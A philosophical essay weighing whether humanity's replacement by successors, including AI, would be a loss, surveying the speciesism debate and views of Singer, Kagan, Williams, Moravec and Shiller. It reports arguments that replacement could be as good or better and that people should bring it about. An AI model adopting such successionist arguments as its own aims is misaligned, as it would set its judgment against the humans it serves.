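# Would it be a loss if other agents replaced humanity? The argument from impartiality between species

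## The argument and its parts

The argument from impartiality between species is an argument in ethics that replacing humanity with other agents would be no loss if they did the things that make a future good as well as humans would have done them. Its supporters hold that species membership has no moral weight in itself, and that a future is good because of what its inhabitants do in it, such as inquiry, art, friendship and the care of others. The other agents, called the successors, might be machines, a species from another planet, or human descendants so altered that no biologist would class them as *Homo sapiens*. Much of the literature uses machines as its example, but the argument does not depend on that choice.

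Part of the reasoning dates from the 1970s, when Peter Singer and other critics of speciesism, thinking of farm and laboratory animals, objected to giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured machines as humanity's heirs and expected that they could carry on human culture "without us, and without the genes that built us" (passage reproduced on organism.earth). Philosophers later took up the question. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) asks whether it matters when humanity ends, and *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives. Moravec's idea still has an audience. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host telling his dinner guests, all AI workers,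 that theirs is the last generation that will need to think about procreating biologically.

### Two futures

The comparison is between two imagined futures. In Future H, humans continue for another 10,000 years. In Future S, the last human generation lives out its life unharmed, and successors carry on the same science, art, friendship and care for just as long and just as well. The successors match the humans of Future H in number and in welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The comparison leaves open why humans stop having children in Future S. They may have chosen to stop, drifted into it, or carried out somebody's plan.

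Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century or so in either future, so H benefits them less than it seems to. In both futures, strangers will be running the laboratories and bringing up the children. Few people regard the ordinary turnover of generations as a loss to humanity. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'* (2024), finds the same attitude in the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes of humanity as something that lasts while particular people come and go. Anyone who thinks S is worse than H must therefore explain what the line of strangers in H has that the one in S lacks.

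*Homo sapiens* dies out in Future S, and yet some writers would deny that human extinction has occurred. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on threats to humanity's survival, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend the word "human" to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. The philosopher Émile Torres discusses both definitions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), and points out that two people who agree that humanity must not go extinct may want quite different things. Two labels that Torres used in Salon (2023) help here. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of the species, whatever comes after it. Final extinction is the case in which the species disappears and leaves no successors. Future S is terminal without being final; in plainer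 words, it is extinction with successors. (Bostrom's wording would also shut out visitors from another planet, whom the argument from impartiality admits on the same terms as machines.)

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process with whatever suffering and early death it brings, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Future S excludes the usual harms of Going Extinct by stipulation, so the remaining possible objections are to Being Extinct or to the conduct of whoever brought it about.

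### The premises and the conclusion

The argument has three premises.

1. The species an outcome's inhabitants belong to makes no difference in itself to how good the outcome is.
2. How good an outcome is depends only on which valuable activities go on in it and how well, not on who carries them on.
3. The successors would carry on the same valuable activities at least as well as humans would have.

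The no-loss conclusion is that the outcome in which successors replace humans is no worse than the outcome in which humans continue.

An outcome here is a whole course of history. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible histories that share the actual past but differ in whether humans survive beyond some date. He takes goodness to be agent-neutral, so his ranking of these histories doesn't reflect any particular individual's perspective. The argument's premises need the same assumption, because the first would be false if "good" meant "good from a human point of view".

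Suppose someone lists every valuable activity in Future H, with a mark for how well it goes, and then makes the same list for Future S. By the third premise, each mark for S is at least as high as the corresponding mark for H. By the second premise, nothing outside the lists affects how good either future is. So S is at least as good as H, provided that doing a valuable thing better never makes the future as a whole worse. That is an extra assumption, though a mild one. The argument doesn't need it for the two futures above, because their lists are identical, which makes the futures equally good.

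The derivation did not need the first premise. The second premise, that it never matters who carries on an activity, already implies the first, that it never matters which species does. (This holds only if the entries on the list leave out who does the activity. An entry such as "bringing up human children" would make species matter again.) The first premise is still important because many readers already accept it, from the case against speciesism, and may wrongly feel that this commits them to the second.

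### From ignoring species to ignoring who

Replacement can seem like a loss even when only one species is involved. Suppose a woman's oldest friend moves away for good, and a newcomer who is just as funny and loyal takes the friend's place. She thinks something has been lost, and species cannot explain why, since both friends are human and what she cares about is which person it is. A defender of the second premise can reply that the loss is hers, and that the world contains as much good friendship as before. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the irrelevance of species.

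Tom Regan, the philosopher of animal rights, held a view of this kind about individuals. He rejected species bias as firmly as Singer did, and thought every "subject-of-a-life", roughly a being whose life matters to it, has equal inherent value. In the passage from *The Case for Animal Rights* that the National Humanities Center (2011) reproduces, he denies that benefits to others can justify intentionally harming any such subject. According to the lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, he objected that utilitarians see individuals as "replaceable receptacles of value". A follower of Regan can therefore accept the first premise and reject the second. They might still not object to Future S, because the last humans come to no harm in it. If Regan is right, the second premise does not follow from the first, but the no-loss conclusion could still be true.

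History can also matter even if species does not. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains and still much like people in their psychology. Many would consider this outcome very different from ordinary extinction. Mogensen thinks that what has to survive depends on why one cares. People who want to conserve valuable things that already exist will want descendants with minds and bodies similar to those of present people, which excludes radically alien ones. People who care about the values that govern the future can accept very strange descendants, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Neither group has to appeal to species, yet both could rank two futures differently when the same activities go on in each. The first group could do so because different kinds of beings carry out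 the activities, and the second because the successors came to their values by conquest or accident instead of through changes that present people could endorse.

A philosopher writing for the Canadian Philosophical Association leans much further towards the second premise. The philosopher imagines future humans who torture children as an art form, and a rival, unrelated species that supports what people today care about most. The philosopher concludes that present people should do what they can to help the rival species against their own descendants, and gives shared descent no weight in this case. But the philosopher also gives two reasons for caring about future humans in the ordinary case, one of which is that they and present people will think of each other as "us". Successors could match humans exactly in science and art without having that relationship with them. The successors in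 Future S might remember humans as their own forebears, or might regard them much as humans regard trilobites.

Finneron-Burns comes closest to stating the second premise outright, though she rejects it. She observes that if humanity consists in what humans can do, it could continue without any humans, and she reads Bostrom and Ord as willing to accept this. Part of the view's appeal comes from cases like her Stupid Virus, an infection that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but without complex language, art or science, and most people would feel that what they valued had gone. The case is persuasive, but it shows only that these activities are necessary, while the second premise requires them to be sufficient. Finneron-Burns thinks they are not. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and holds that it is no better for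 intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. She would consider Future S equivalent in value to extinction without successors.

Her support for such a strong verdict is weak. She borrows Bernard Williams's contrast between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us, and suggests that it may matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things. It may well, but something can matter to us without making the outcome worse from an impartial standpoint, and the premises rank H and S from that standpoint.

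A thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake, apart from anything it leads to. Johann Frick thinks that humanity has final value, and on Fanciullo's reading he locates the goodness of humanity's survival partly there and partly in the value of future lives. If that is right, welfare is not all that matters, but this does not yet give a reason to rank H above S. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick thinks humanity is special because of a set of capacities: language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science, and a sense of history. The successors in Future S have all of these capacities. To rank S lower, a defender of final value has to attach that value to humanity in particular and explain why.

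### No worse, better, and what anyone should do

Everything so far concerns the ranking of outcomes. Whether anyone may bring an outcome about is a separate question, because an outcome can be better and still be wrong to bring about. It would be wrong, for example, for a family to move into a house while its owners are out at dinner, even if the family would make better use of it. Torres distinguishes evaluative questions, about good and bad, from deontic questions, about right and wrong. Mogensen assumes that the ranking of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, but allows that other considerations can matter too.

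Discussions of replacement can conflate three claims. The weakest is the no-loss conclusion, that S is no worse than H. A stronger claim is that S may be better, if the successors achieve more than humans would have or live happier lives. The strongest is that people should bring S about, which Shiller defends for artificial creatures whose lives would be significantly better than human ones. The no-loss conclusion does not by itself support this last claim, because if H and S are equally good, their value gives nobody a reason to replace one with the other.

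| Objection | What the objector disputes | Claims it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Partiality towards humans | That people must act on an impartial ranking | Only that people should bring S about |
| A value that only humans carry | The second premise | That S is no worse, and through it the other two |
| Doubt about the successors | The third premise | All three for any real successors, none for the imagined S |
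| The badness of extinction | That the end of the species costs nothing in itself | That S is no worse, and through it the other two |
| The rights of those replaced | That anyone may impose the change | Only that people should bring S about |

The entries for human value and for extinction need a qualification. If S lacks something precious that H has, S is worse when the two are otherwise equal. But a much richer future with successors could still be better overall, because its gains could outweigh that loss. Showing that replacement would involve some loss refutes the no-loss conclusion for Future S, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

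Partiality involves agent-relative reasons, which one agent may have and another lack. A parent on a beach has a reason to save their own child that a stranger nearby does not share. The online essay *why i am not a successionist* makes this objection. Its author agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but still opposes replacement by AI out of preference for their own kind. They would not have their family sterilised or killed to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. This comparison looks stronger than it is because sterilising and killing are wrong in themselves. The preference would remain if replacement involved neither, though, and the three premises do not forbid it. Lenman's position is similar. He argues that from an impersonal perspective it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, but that people have good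 local and personal reasons to want others to come after them and remember their work.

Of the objections, doubt about the successors changes the ethical argument least. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay on Moravec and his allies, argues that what triumphant robots would count as good might have nothing to do with what humans count as good. But the publisher's description of Moravec's later book *Robot*, on AbeBooks, quotes him as saying that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". If the essay is right, actual machines would not produce Future S, and there would be strong reason to keep them from taking over, but the comparison between H and S would not change. Shiller grants that it is reasonable to doubt whether artificial minds are possible, or whether anyone could know that they existed. But he calls this a precarious position for people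 who strongly reject his conclusion, since a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt and leave them with the moral question still to answer.

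## The first premise: species membership does not count in itself

Philosophers developed most of the case for the first premise while asking whether a human's interests outweigh an animal's equal interests. Few of them were thinking about machines or aliens. Some of their reasoning applies easily to humanity's successors, but some of it hardly applies at all.

### From the point of view of the universe

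The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should do whatever produces the most good, whoever receives it. In a passage that Hopster quotes in *Science and Speciesism* (2022), he held that no individual's good matters more than any other's from the point of view of the universe. This point of view is a metaphor for the judgement of someone with no particular place in the world and nobody to favour.

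On Sidgwick's view, a good is worth the same whoever has it, but individuals can still gain or lose different amounts. If a bereavement harms a woman more than a day's boredom harms a hen, the bereavement matters more because the harm is greater, not because the woman is human.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer drew on Sidgwick for his principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires people to give equal weight to equal interests. Something is in a being's interests if it is good for that being, and two interests are equal if they make the same difference to the welfare of those who have them. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet imagines a human, Hugh, who benefits from listening to Chopin, and a pig, Pete, who benefits just as much from wallowing in mud. Under Singer's principle, the two interests have the same weight.

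Giving interests equal weight need not mean treating every animal the same. A dog, for example, has no use for a vote. Singer also thinks that death is a greater loss for some beings than for others, depending on how aware they were of existing over time and how good their future would have been. He can therefore save a person before a mouse without violating his principle. In 1986 the philosopher Carl Cohen objected that people who refuse to distinguish between species will misjudge their obligations. As Hopster answers, this overlooks that Singer allows for differences in what each animal has at stake.

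Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, recalled coining the word "speciesism" in 1970. He used it in a leaflet, and a few months later Singer, then a graduate student, contacted him. Singer later defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species. Calling it a prejudice presupposes that it is a fault. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, prefers to define it neutrally as the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other species, which leaves open whether someone could hold the view for good reasons.

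### The comparison with racism and sexism

Ryder's comparison of race and species was loose. He wrote in 1971 that both are vague terms used to classify creatures largely by appearance, and that discrimination is illogical in the same way in both cases. Cohen replied that species differ in morally relevant ways, whereas races do not. Singer's version avoids this objection because it applies only to cases where the interests are equal.

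Suppose that two people, one black and one white, have burns that hurt equally and will heal equally fast. A racist who gives the white patient's pain more weight can appeal only to race, because the pain is the same. A sexist who favours a man over a woman with the same burn can likewise appeal only to sex. Lee then supposes that a human and an octopus are in equal pain. Speciesists think the human's pain matters more because the one in pain is human, not because it hurts more or will have worse effects. All three discount an interest because of the group its owner belongs to.

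To show from this resemblance that speciesism is wrong, the critic has to say what is wrong with racism and sexism. Singer's answer is that racists and sexists give unequal weight to equal interests. Speciesists do the same, so anyone who condemns racism for this reason should condemn speciesism too, unless they can point to a relevant difference. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, calls this consistency reasoning.

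People who look for a morally relevant difference between humans and other animals usually point to reason, language or self-awareness. But infants and some people with severe cognitive impairments lack these capacities, and some animals may have them to some degree. According to the argument from species overlap, no trait is found in all humans without also being found in many animals.

Successors make the search harder still, because those of Future S can reason and talk as well as any human. They are less like pigs than like the title character of Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, whose pupils on Earth mistreat him. The teacher has a human's intelligence, sensitivity and concerns, but a different kind of body. The philosopher James Rachels, whom Jaquet quotes, thought this difference surely could not justify treating him with less respect. Plenty of people who eat pork would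 agree, and they can accept the first premise for beings like the teacher while still rejecting what Singer says about pigs.

Machines raise a small difficulty because they belong to no species. *Arguments Against Speciesism*, a forum post, extends equal concern for suffering to aliens and to "uploads", minds that run on computers, but admits that the second extension needs another name, such as anti-"substratism". On Jaquet's account, a trait is irrelevant if it is merely biological, meaning that beings have it through their bodies and it entails nothing about their minds, as with eye colour. By the same reasoning, the material of a body should not matter in itself. If silicon turned out to be incapable of feeling, the material would matter, but only as evidence about the mind.

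### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, long found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016). In a passage quoted in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (Director 2020), he says that people are prejudiced when they hold a view on evidence they would not accept elsewhere. Racists and sexists fit this description because they cling to claims about intelligence or moral character on far weaker evidence than they normally require.

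Kagan argues that a speciesist need not make any such claim. She may simply find, on reflection, that human pain seems to count for more. If she gives weight to moral intuitions on other subjects, she is applying the same standard here. Kagan adds that Singer also relies on intuition when he counts only the interests of sentient beings (those that can feel). Kagan doubts that anyone could defend this restriction in any other way.

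This defence would also cover a more careful racist, who dropped the false claims about intelligence and reported only that white people's pain seems to him to count for more. By Kagan's test he would no longer be prejudiced, yet hardly anyone would think his view more acceptable. Hopster likewise objects that Kagan never explains why racists and sexists could not use the speciesist's principle. The comparison with sentience is also weaker than it looks, because, as Lee points out, some non-human animals clearly have interests, while nothing without consciousness clearly has any. Someone who ignores an octopus's pain therefore discounts an existing interest, whereas someone who gives no weight to a fern may not be discounting any.

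Jaquet reports that Singer accused Kagan of attacking a straw man. Singer holds that speciesism is wrong because it violates the principle of equal consideration, whatever evidence the speciesist has. His reply therefore relies heavily on that principle, and Kagan had already raised a dilemma about its phrase "like interests".

The phrase might mean interests that affect welfare equally. In that case the principle seems to have counterexamples. If two prisoners are equally miserable, but one is innocent and the other is being justly punished for a terrible crime, many people think the innocent one's misery counts for more. The phrase might instead mean interests that are alike in every morally relevant way. Then nobody could object to the principle, but speciesists could accept it and still say that species is one of those ways.

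Singer chose the first meaning and answered that utilitarians can justify punishment, chiefly because it deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan was asking whether deserved suffering matters less, not whether to punish the guilty, and equal consideration implies that it does not matter less. Jaquet also argues that Singer's principle of equal consideration assumes what speciesists deny. Singer tries to derive the principle from human equality, but equal consideration for all *human* interests would secure human equality just as well.

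The first premise can be true even if Singer's principle of equal consideration is false. Some people think that a murderer's suffering counts for less, and others give extra weight to the worst off. Both views conflict with Singer's principle, but people can hold either one and apply it to humans and their successors alike, without giving any weight to species.

Jaquet offers a replacement for Singer's argument. He argues that people should give equal consideration to the equal interests of beings whose differences are merely biological, and that humans differ from all non-humans only in this way. He tests the principle on parenthood. Parents seem to owe their own children special concern, but it would be wrong of them to favour a biological child over an adopted one because of biology alone, so the social bond is what matters. He thinks age works similarly, because someone with a twenty-year-old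 mind in a ten-year-old body should be allowed to vote.

The replacement also has a weakness, since Jaquet allows that some speciesists might reject its main principle. The obvious way for a speciesist of Kagan's kind to do so is to say that species is the one bodily trait that counts. It is hard to prove her wrong, but skin colour, sex and body shape all turned out to be irrelevant, so she needs to explain why species should be the exception.

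### Critics who reject the comparison

Director has a different reason for rejecting the charge of prejudice. He takes a belief to rest on prejudice if it is irrational and the believer ignores the evidence and has bad motives. He observes that serious philosophers stand on both sides, and he counts Bernard Williams, Martha Nussbaum and T. M. Scanlon among the speciesists. He argues that at least some of these speciesists are epistemic peers of their critics, meaning that they are about equally able, informed and sincere. A critic who accepts someone as a peer cannot consistently call her prejudiced.

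Director doesn't conclude that speciesism is true, and he says that other arguments against it may succeed. He argues only that people who hold the view aren't at fault for holding it, which has no bearing on whether the view is true. Able and sincere people can be wrong about what matters, and the first premise requires only that speciesists are wrong.

*Slandering Speciesism* goes further and defends speciesism outright. It argues that critics conflate the claim that being human is enough for full moral standing with the claim that nothing else is enough. On this account, most people believe only the first claim, and can accept the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as moral equals. The corresponding form of racism would be the harmless belief that members of one's own race are one's equals, without denying that other people are too.

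The philosopher's positive argument is that moral reasoning starts from "we", and that species is the deepest category to which people assign themselves. It is unclear why species should come before the category of beings who can reason together, which would include the Martian teacher. But this dispute makes little difference to the argument about successors, because the philosopher, though a defender of speciesism, would accept them as equals anyway. Williams defends favouring humans by appealing to loyalty to one's own side, so his defence is more about partiality than about the ranking of outcomes.

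### Kagan's alternative

Kagan suspects that most people are not speciesists. In the lecture his article is based on, he used the example of Superman, whom nobody thinks less important because he belongs to another species. Kagan suggests that people value being a person, by which he means being self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

The difficulty for this suggestion is that some humans with severe brain damage are not persons in Kagan's sense and cannot become persons, yet most people think they count for more than an animal with a similar mind. Kagan replies that these humans could have been persons if their early development had gone differently, whereas the animal could not. He calls these humans modal persons. Modal personism is the view that persons and modal persons have higher status, and Kagan is not confident that anyone can adequately defend it.

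In *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer responds coolly to the idea that someone's interests count for more because the typical adults of their species are persons. He agrees that this is not speciesism, but points out that defenders of natural law ethics have long held it and critics have long attacked it. According to BioEdge's *Peter Singer under fire, again*, he means the view that those defenders use to argue against abortion and against euthanasia for people with profound intellectual disabilities.

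DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, asks why it should matter what someone could have been. When a kicker in American football misses a kick he could easily have made, the fans have more to regret, but the team still gets no points. DeGrazia then compares two infants born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. One lost them through an accident in the womb, and the other never had the genes for them. If genes are essential to who someone is, as Kagan suggests, only the first infant could have been a person. Modal personism, which gives moral weight to the fact that someone could have been a person, would therefore rank the first infant above the second, which seems arbitrary.

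In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan questions Kagan's distinction between modal and potential persons. Kagan's official definition of modal persons covers those who could have been persons but no longer can, which leaves out healthy newborns. It therefore gives an infant without most of its brain a higher status than a healthy one, which McMahan finds impossible to believe. If Kagan widens the definition to include potential persons, it also covers dogs, at least once someone invents a genetic treatment that would gradually give a dog a person's mind. McMahan's example shows how easily nonhumans might come to have modal personhood, which Hopster describes as something that all and only humans have.

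These objections are serious, but they all concern beings who are not persons. The successors in Future S do science, make art and look after one another, so they are already persons. They would have full status on Kagan's view even if the objections to the part about unrealised possibilities succeed.

### Where the intuition comes from

Kagan's speciesist relies on an intuition, and some critics try to discredit it by explaining its origin. Hopster says such debunking arguments usually claim that some process explains why people have the intuition, that this process does not tend to lead people to the truth, and that the intuition therefore lacks justification. Disgust is a standard example. It evolved to protect people from bad food and parasites, and it is a poor guide to whether an act is wrong.

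Hopster thinks the belief that we may favour our own species is a promising target for debunking, because it serves the interests of those who hold it, whether or not it is true. Jaquet argues more specifically that people who eat meat feel a conflict between their diet and their concern for animals, and ease it by believing that animals matter less. Hopster objects that Jaquet tested belief in any morally relevant difference between humans and animals, when even Singer accepts that some such difference exists, and that nobody knows how much of the belief comes from eating meat. Jaquet's explanation also doesn't cover reluctance to see Martians or machines replace humanity. People don't eat them, so that reluctance must have some other source.

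An explanation based on group loyalty applies more directly to the pro-human intuition. Ancestors who sided with their own group probably did better than those who didn't, and would have done so whether or not their group mattered more. But evolution also helps to explain why people think pain is bad, and few philosophers conclude that pain isn't bad. A debunker has to show that the impartial intuition came about in a better way than the pro-human one. Until someone does, the origin of the pro-human intuition is a reason to be less confident in it but doesn't refute it.

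Psychologists came late to the study of speciesism. Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, found fewer than 30 publications on it in psychology journals over 70 years, compared with almost 3,000 on racism. With Jim Everett and Nadira Faber, he developed the Speciesism Scale, a questionnaire that measures how speciesist a person's views are. They compared people's scores with their other attitudes and with choices such as whether to give to a charity for dogs or one for pigs.

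People with higher scores tended to be more racist, sexist and homophobic, and less empathetic and open-minded in their thinking. They also tended to be more willing to help dogs before pigs, although people know that the two animals are about equally intelligent and equally able to suffer. In another comparison, people were much more willing to help a human with a severe mental disability than a chimpanzee, even when they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering. Caviola concludes that species membership itself is a key influence on how people value others.

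The preference for dogs over pigs supports him, but the chimpanzee case is ambiguous, because a modal personist would also choose the disabled human, who could have been a person, over the chimpanzee, who could not. The link with racism is suggestive, but Caviola gives its direction and not its size, and attitudes can occur together without being mistaken for the same reason. The studies also dealt with familiar animals, so the results don't rule out that a person who puts humans before chimpanzees would treat the Martian teacher as an equal.

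### What follows for successors

The case for the first premise is good, then, and better for successors than for animals, because successors would share the traits usually cited to justify favouring humans. But the premise rules out only the claim that Future S is worse than Future H merely because its inhabitants aren't *Homo sapiens*. It leaves open what makes a future good, which might be welfare, personhood, knowledge, friendship or something about how the future came about.

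The premise also leaves open whether the end of a species is a loss. Singer's principle is about the interests of individuals, and a species is not an individual with interests. Hopster notes that environmental ethicists typically give moral weight to the diversity of species itself, and that on their approach it may be right to kill invasive animals to save an endangered species. Valuing diversity need not favour humans, since it would also apply to a rare snail, and a new kind of successor might add as much diversity as humanity's loss removed.

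Kagan's later work could even put humans at a disadvantage. In Ouyang's summary, he now holds that the greater an individual's relevant psychological capacities, the higher its moral status. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains that on this view a harm to a typical human is worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal. Ouyang and Lloyd both doubt that the intuitions Kagan relies on support him. But if he is right, and if the scale does not stop at the human level, successors with much greater capacities would have higher moral status than humans, roughly as humans have higher status than animals. Equal benefits would then count for more when successors received them, and a future full of such successors could be better than Future H even if nobody in it was any happier.

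## The objection from partiality towards our own kind

Someone can agree that species makes no difference to how good a future is and still refuse to make way for successors. Parents do something similar when they spend money on their own child that would do more good for a stranger's. The best-known defence of this attitude towards the human species is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture that Bernard Williams gave towards the end of his life. Williams (1929–2003) was a British philosopher who thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains, and his chief target was utilitarianism. In the lecture he defends loyalty to humans and also denies that the universe provides any standpoint from which humans, or anything else, could be important or unimportant. Loyalty to humans is compatible with the conclusion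 that replacing them would be no loss, but if there is no such standpoint, that conclusion may be meaningless.

### Important to whom?

According to Williams, most Renaissance writers assumed that humans have a definite measure of importance in the scheme of things. Some celebrated humans as the most perfect of creatures. Luther thought them hideously fallen, but believed that even their fall mattered absolutely, because it mattered to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell kept the same assumption when he wrote about the tiny earth and the pitiless universe. Russell thought human importance was vanishingly small, but still treated this as a fact about the cosmos. Williams calls this a muddle because, if there is no cosmic point of view, there is no test of cosmic significance for human activities to fail.

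Humans can still be important to somebody, and they are important to one another. Williams thinks people need mean no more than this when they put humans first. He also thinks their critics' values have no firmer basis. If a critic says that what matters is reason, language and culture, Williams asks why these are better than what other species do, and mentions the insects, whose variety he considers as spectacular as anything in evolution. People strongly favour culture, but that is a human preference too. To call it "simply better" that the world should contain persons is to imagine the qualities of persons "being cheered on by the universe". In his description of the lecture, on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, he accused the critics of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

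A supporter of replacement faces the same question. She no longer favours humans but still favours inquiry, art and friendship, and Williams would say that she has merely moved from one human attachment to another.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of lecture notes on the text, offers a good reply. People who judge that humans are *not* more important also judge from a human point of view, so they don't need a cosmic one. The notes add that valuing complex culture gives a reason that can also be applied to animals, whereas valuing human life because it is human does not. People can therefore be impartial without a cosmic point of view, though they cannot claim that such a point of view supports their judgments.

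Williams also attacks a model that many utilitarians use to explain impartiality. They imagine an observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes all of it on equally. Williams thinks that anyone who did this, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu answered that such an observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes their replies and defends Williams with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha says he would not torture one child to death to make everyone else happy. Grau suspects that an observer at all like a sane and decent person would find little consolation in the world's pleasures.

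He may be right about anyone who had to feel it all, but people can rank two futures without feeling them, just as a doctor can compare two treatments for burns without being in pain. Future H and Future S also contain the same amount of suffering, so an observer horrified by one would be equally horrified by the other.

### "It's a human being"

Critics of speciesism ask what reason there is to put humans first. Williams answers that "it's a human being" is already a reason. If people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking how rational or self-aware the people inside are.

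He thinks racism and sexism work differently from partiality towards humans. Few racists have thought that someone's race was by itself a sufficient reason to discriminate. They discriminated without comment until somebody made them explain, and then they made false claims about intelligence and character. People who favour humans say so openly and seldom give a further reason of that kind, and often they could not. It is hard to see, for instance, why having literature and technology should settle whether humans may eat pigs.

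Savulescu objected that this difference is an accident, since a racist could also appeal to race without giving any further reason. Grau correctly replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and never said that they had to work that way. But Williams also concedes that the difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, so it does little to justify the attitude. People who offer a reason without further support are relying on how obvious it seems to them. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, points out that thinkers in various times and places have found it obvious that they had special obligations to their own race or religion, and that most contemporary ethicists do not.

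The burning building is also a weaker example than it looks. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change the message so that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. The case for sending every available rescuer then seems much weaker, which suggests that people had been responding mainly to the idea of persons being inside. In another version, one room holds a permanently unconscious human and the other a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. Pugh et al. think that a rescuer who can reach only one room must save the extraterrestrial. In their last version, the human and the extraterrestrial are both persons, and Pugh et al. find it at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. This last version is the relevant one for replacement, because the successors in Future S are persons too.

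Savulescu also objected that species is an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes or by who can breed with whom. He imagined people discovering that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon, and thought they would not much mind. Grau accepts this, but thinks it shows only that the biologist's concept of a species has no moral importance. He says the concept that matters is the everyday idea of a fellow human being, which is far older than genetics and would still include the people made of silicon. He takes this reply from the philosophers Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita, and finds a similar thought in Patrone (2013), *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*.

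Diamond's best-known example is that people do not eat their dead. A corpse cannot think or feel, so people cannot be refraining out of respect for its capacities. Grau uses the example against Savulescu, who had argued that people value personhood rather than humanity, citing how hospitals treat permanently unconscious patients. McMahan, whom Grau also quotes, thinks that how we should treat a being depends on its individual characteristics. He admits that his view makes it hard to justify treating human and animal remains differently, but asks whether this is a reason to doubt his view or the practice.

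Few people would give up treating human corpses with respect, and Diamond seems right that being human matters to them in a way that no list of capacities explains. But her example concerns how to treat humans who have already lived. People who respect corpses don't think the world is better for having more of them. Similarly, someone can owe special regard to every existing human without having any view about whether more humans should come after them.

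### The visitors

Williams thinks that loyalty to the species usually goes unnoticed because no other creature on earth can argue back. With animals, he says, the only question is how humans should treat them. He therefore imagines intelligent visitors from space. In one version, they are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and they want to live very close to humans. In another, they are fairly good-looking and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

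Humans would probably disagree about what to do. Williams calls the two sides collaborators and resisters, and compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against a larger group. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks people already have this ethical concept and rely on it whenever they give a human special consideration, but have never needed to make it explicit.

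The collaborators believe that correct moral principles are ones any rational being could share. Williams then supposes that the visitors, who are fair-minded and know human history well, conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. He doesn't claim that the visitors would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But collaborators who hesitated could not be sure that they weren't giving in to one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question that seems to be left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

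Singer answered, in a remark Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thought it fanciful to suppose that a fair-minded judge would ever find removing humanity the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If it really were the only way, he said, people should reject their tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu, less directly, said that people can have reasons of self-interest to fight back even when morality requires them to give way, and he allowed that there might be reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau complains that the appeal to self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether a believer in universal principles can *justify* resistance. He admires Singer's candour, but doubts that argument will ever bring the two sides together, since Singer is willing to accept the consequence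 that Williams presents as absurd.

A believer in universal principles can also answer that such principles need not be utilitarian. They might forbid anyone to kill innocent persons, or to alter their minds without consent, whatever the gain. These rules would bind the visitors as much as humans, and a human could appeal to them to justify resisting, so the story does not show that resisters need loyalty to the species.

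To test loyalty by itself, we have to imagine that the visitors no longer threaten anyone and only ask humans to have no more children. They promise to keep the laboratories and orchestras going afterwards, and they will leave if the answer is no. If humans agreed, the result would be very like Future S. Many people, I suspect most, would refuse. They would not have to show that the visitors would run things worse or that the request wronged anybody, because wanting humanity to continue would be reason enough for them.

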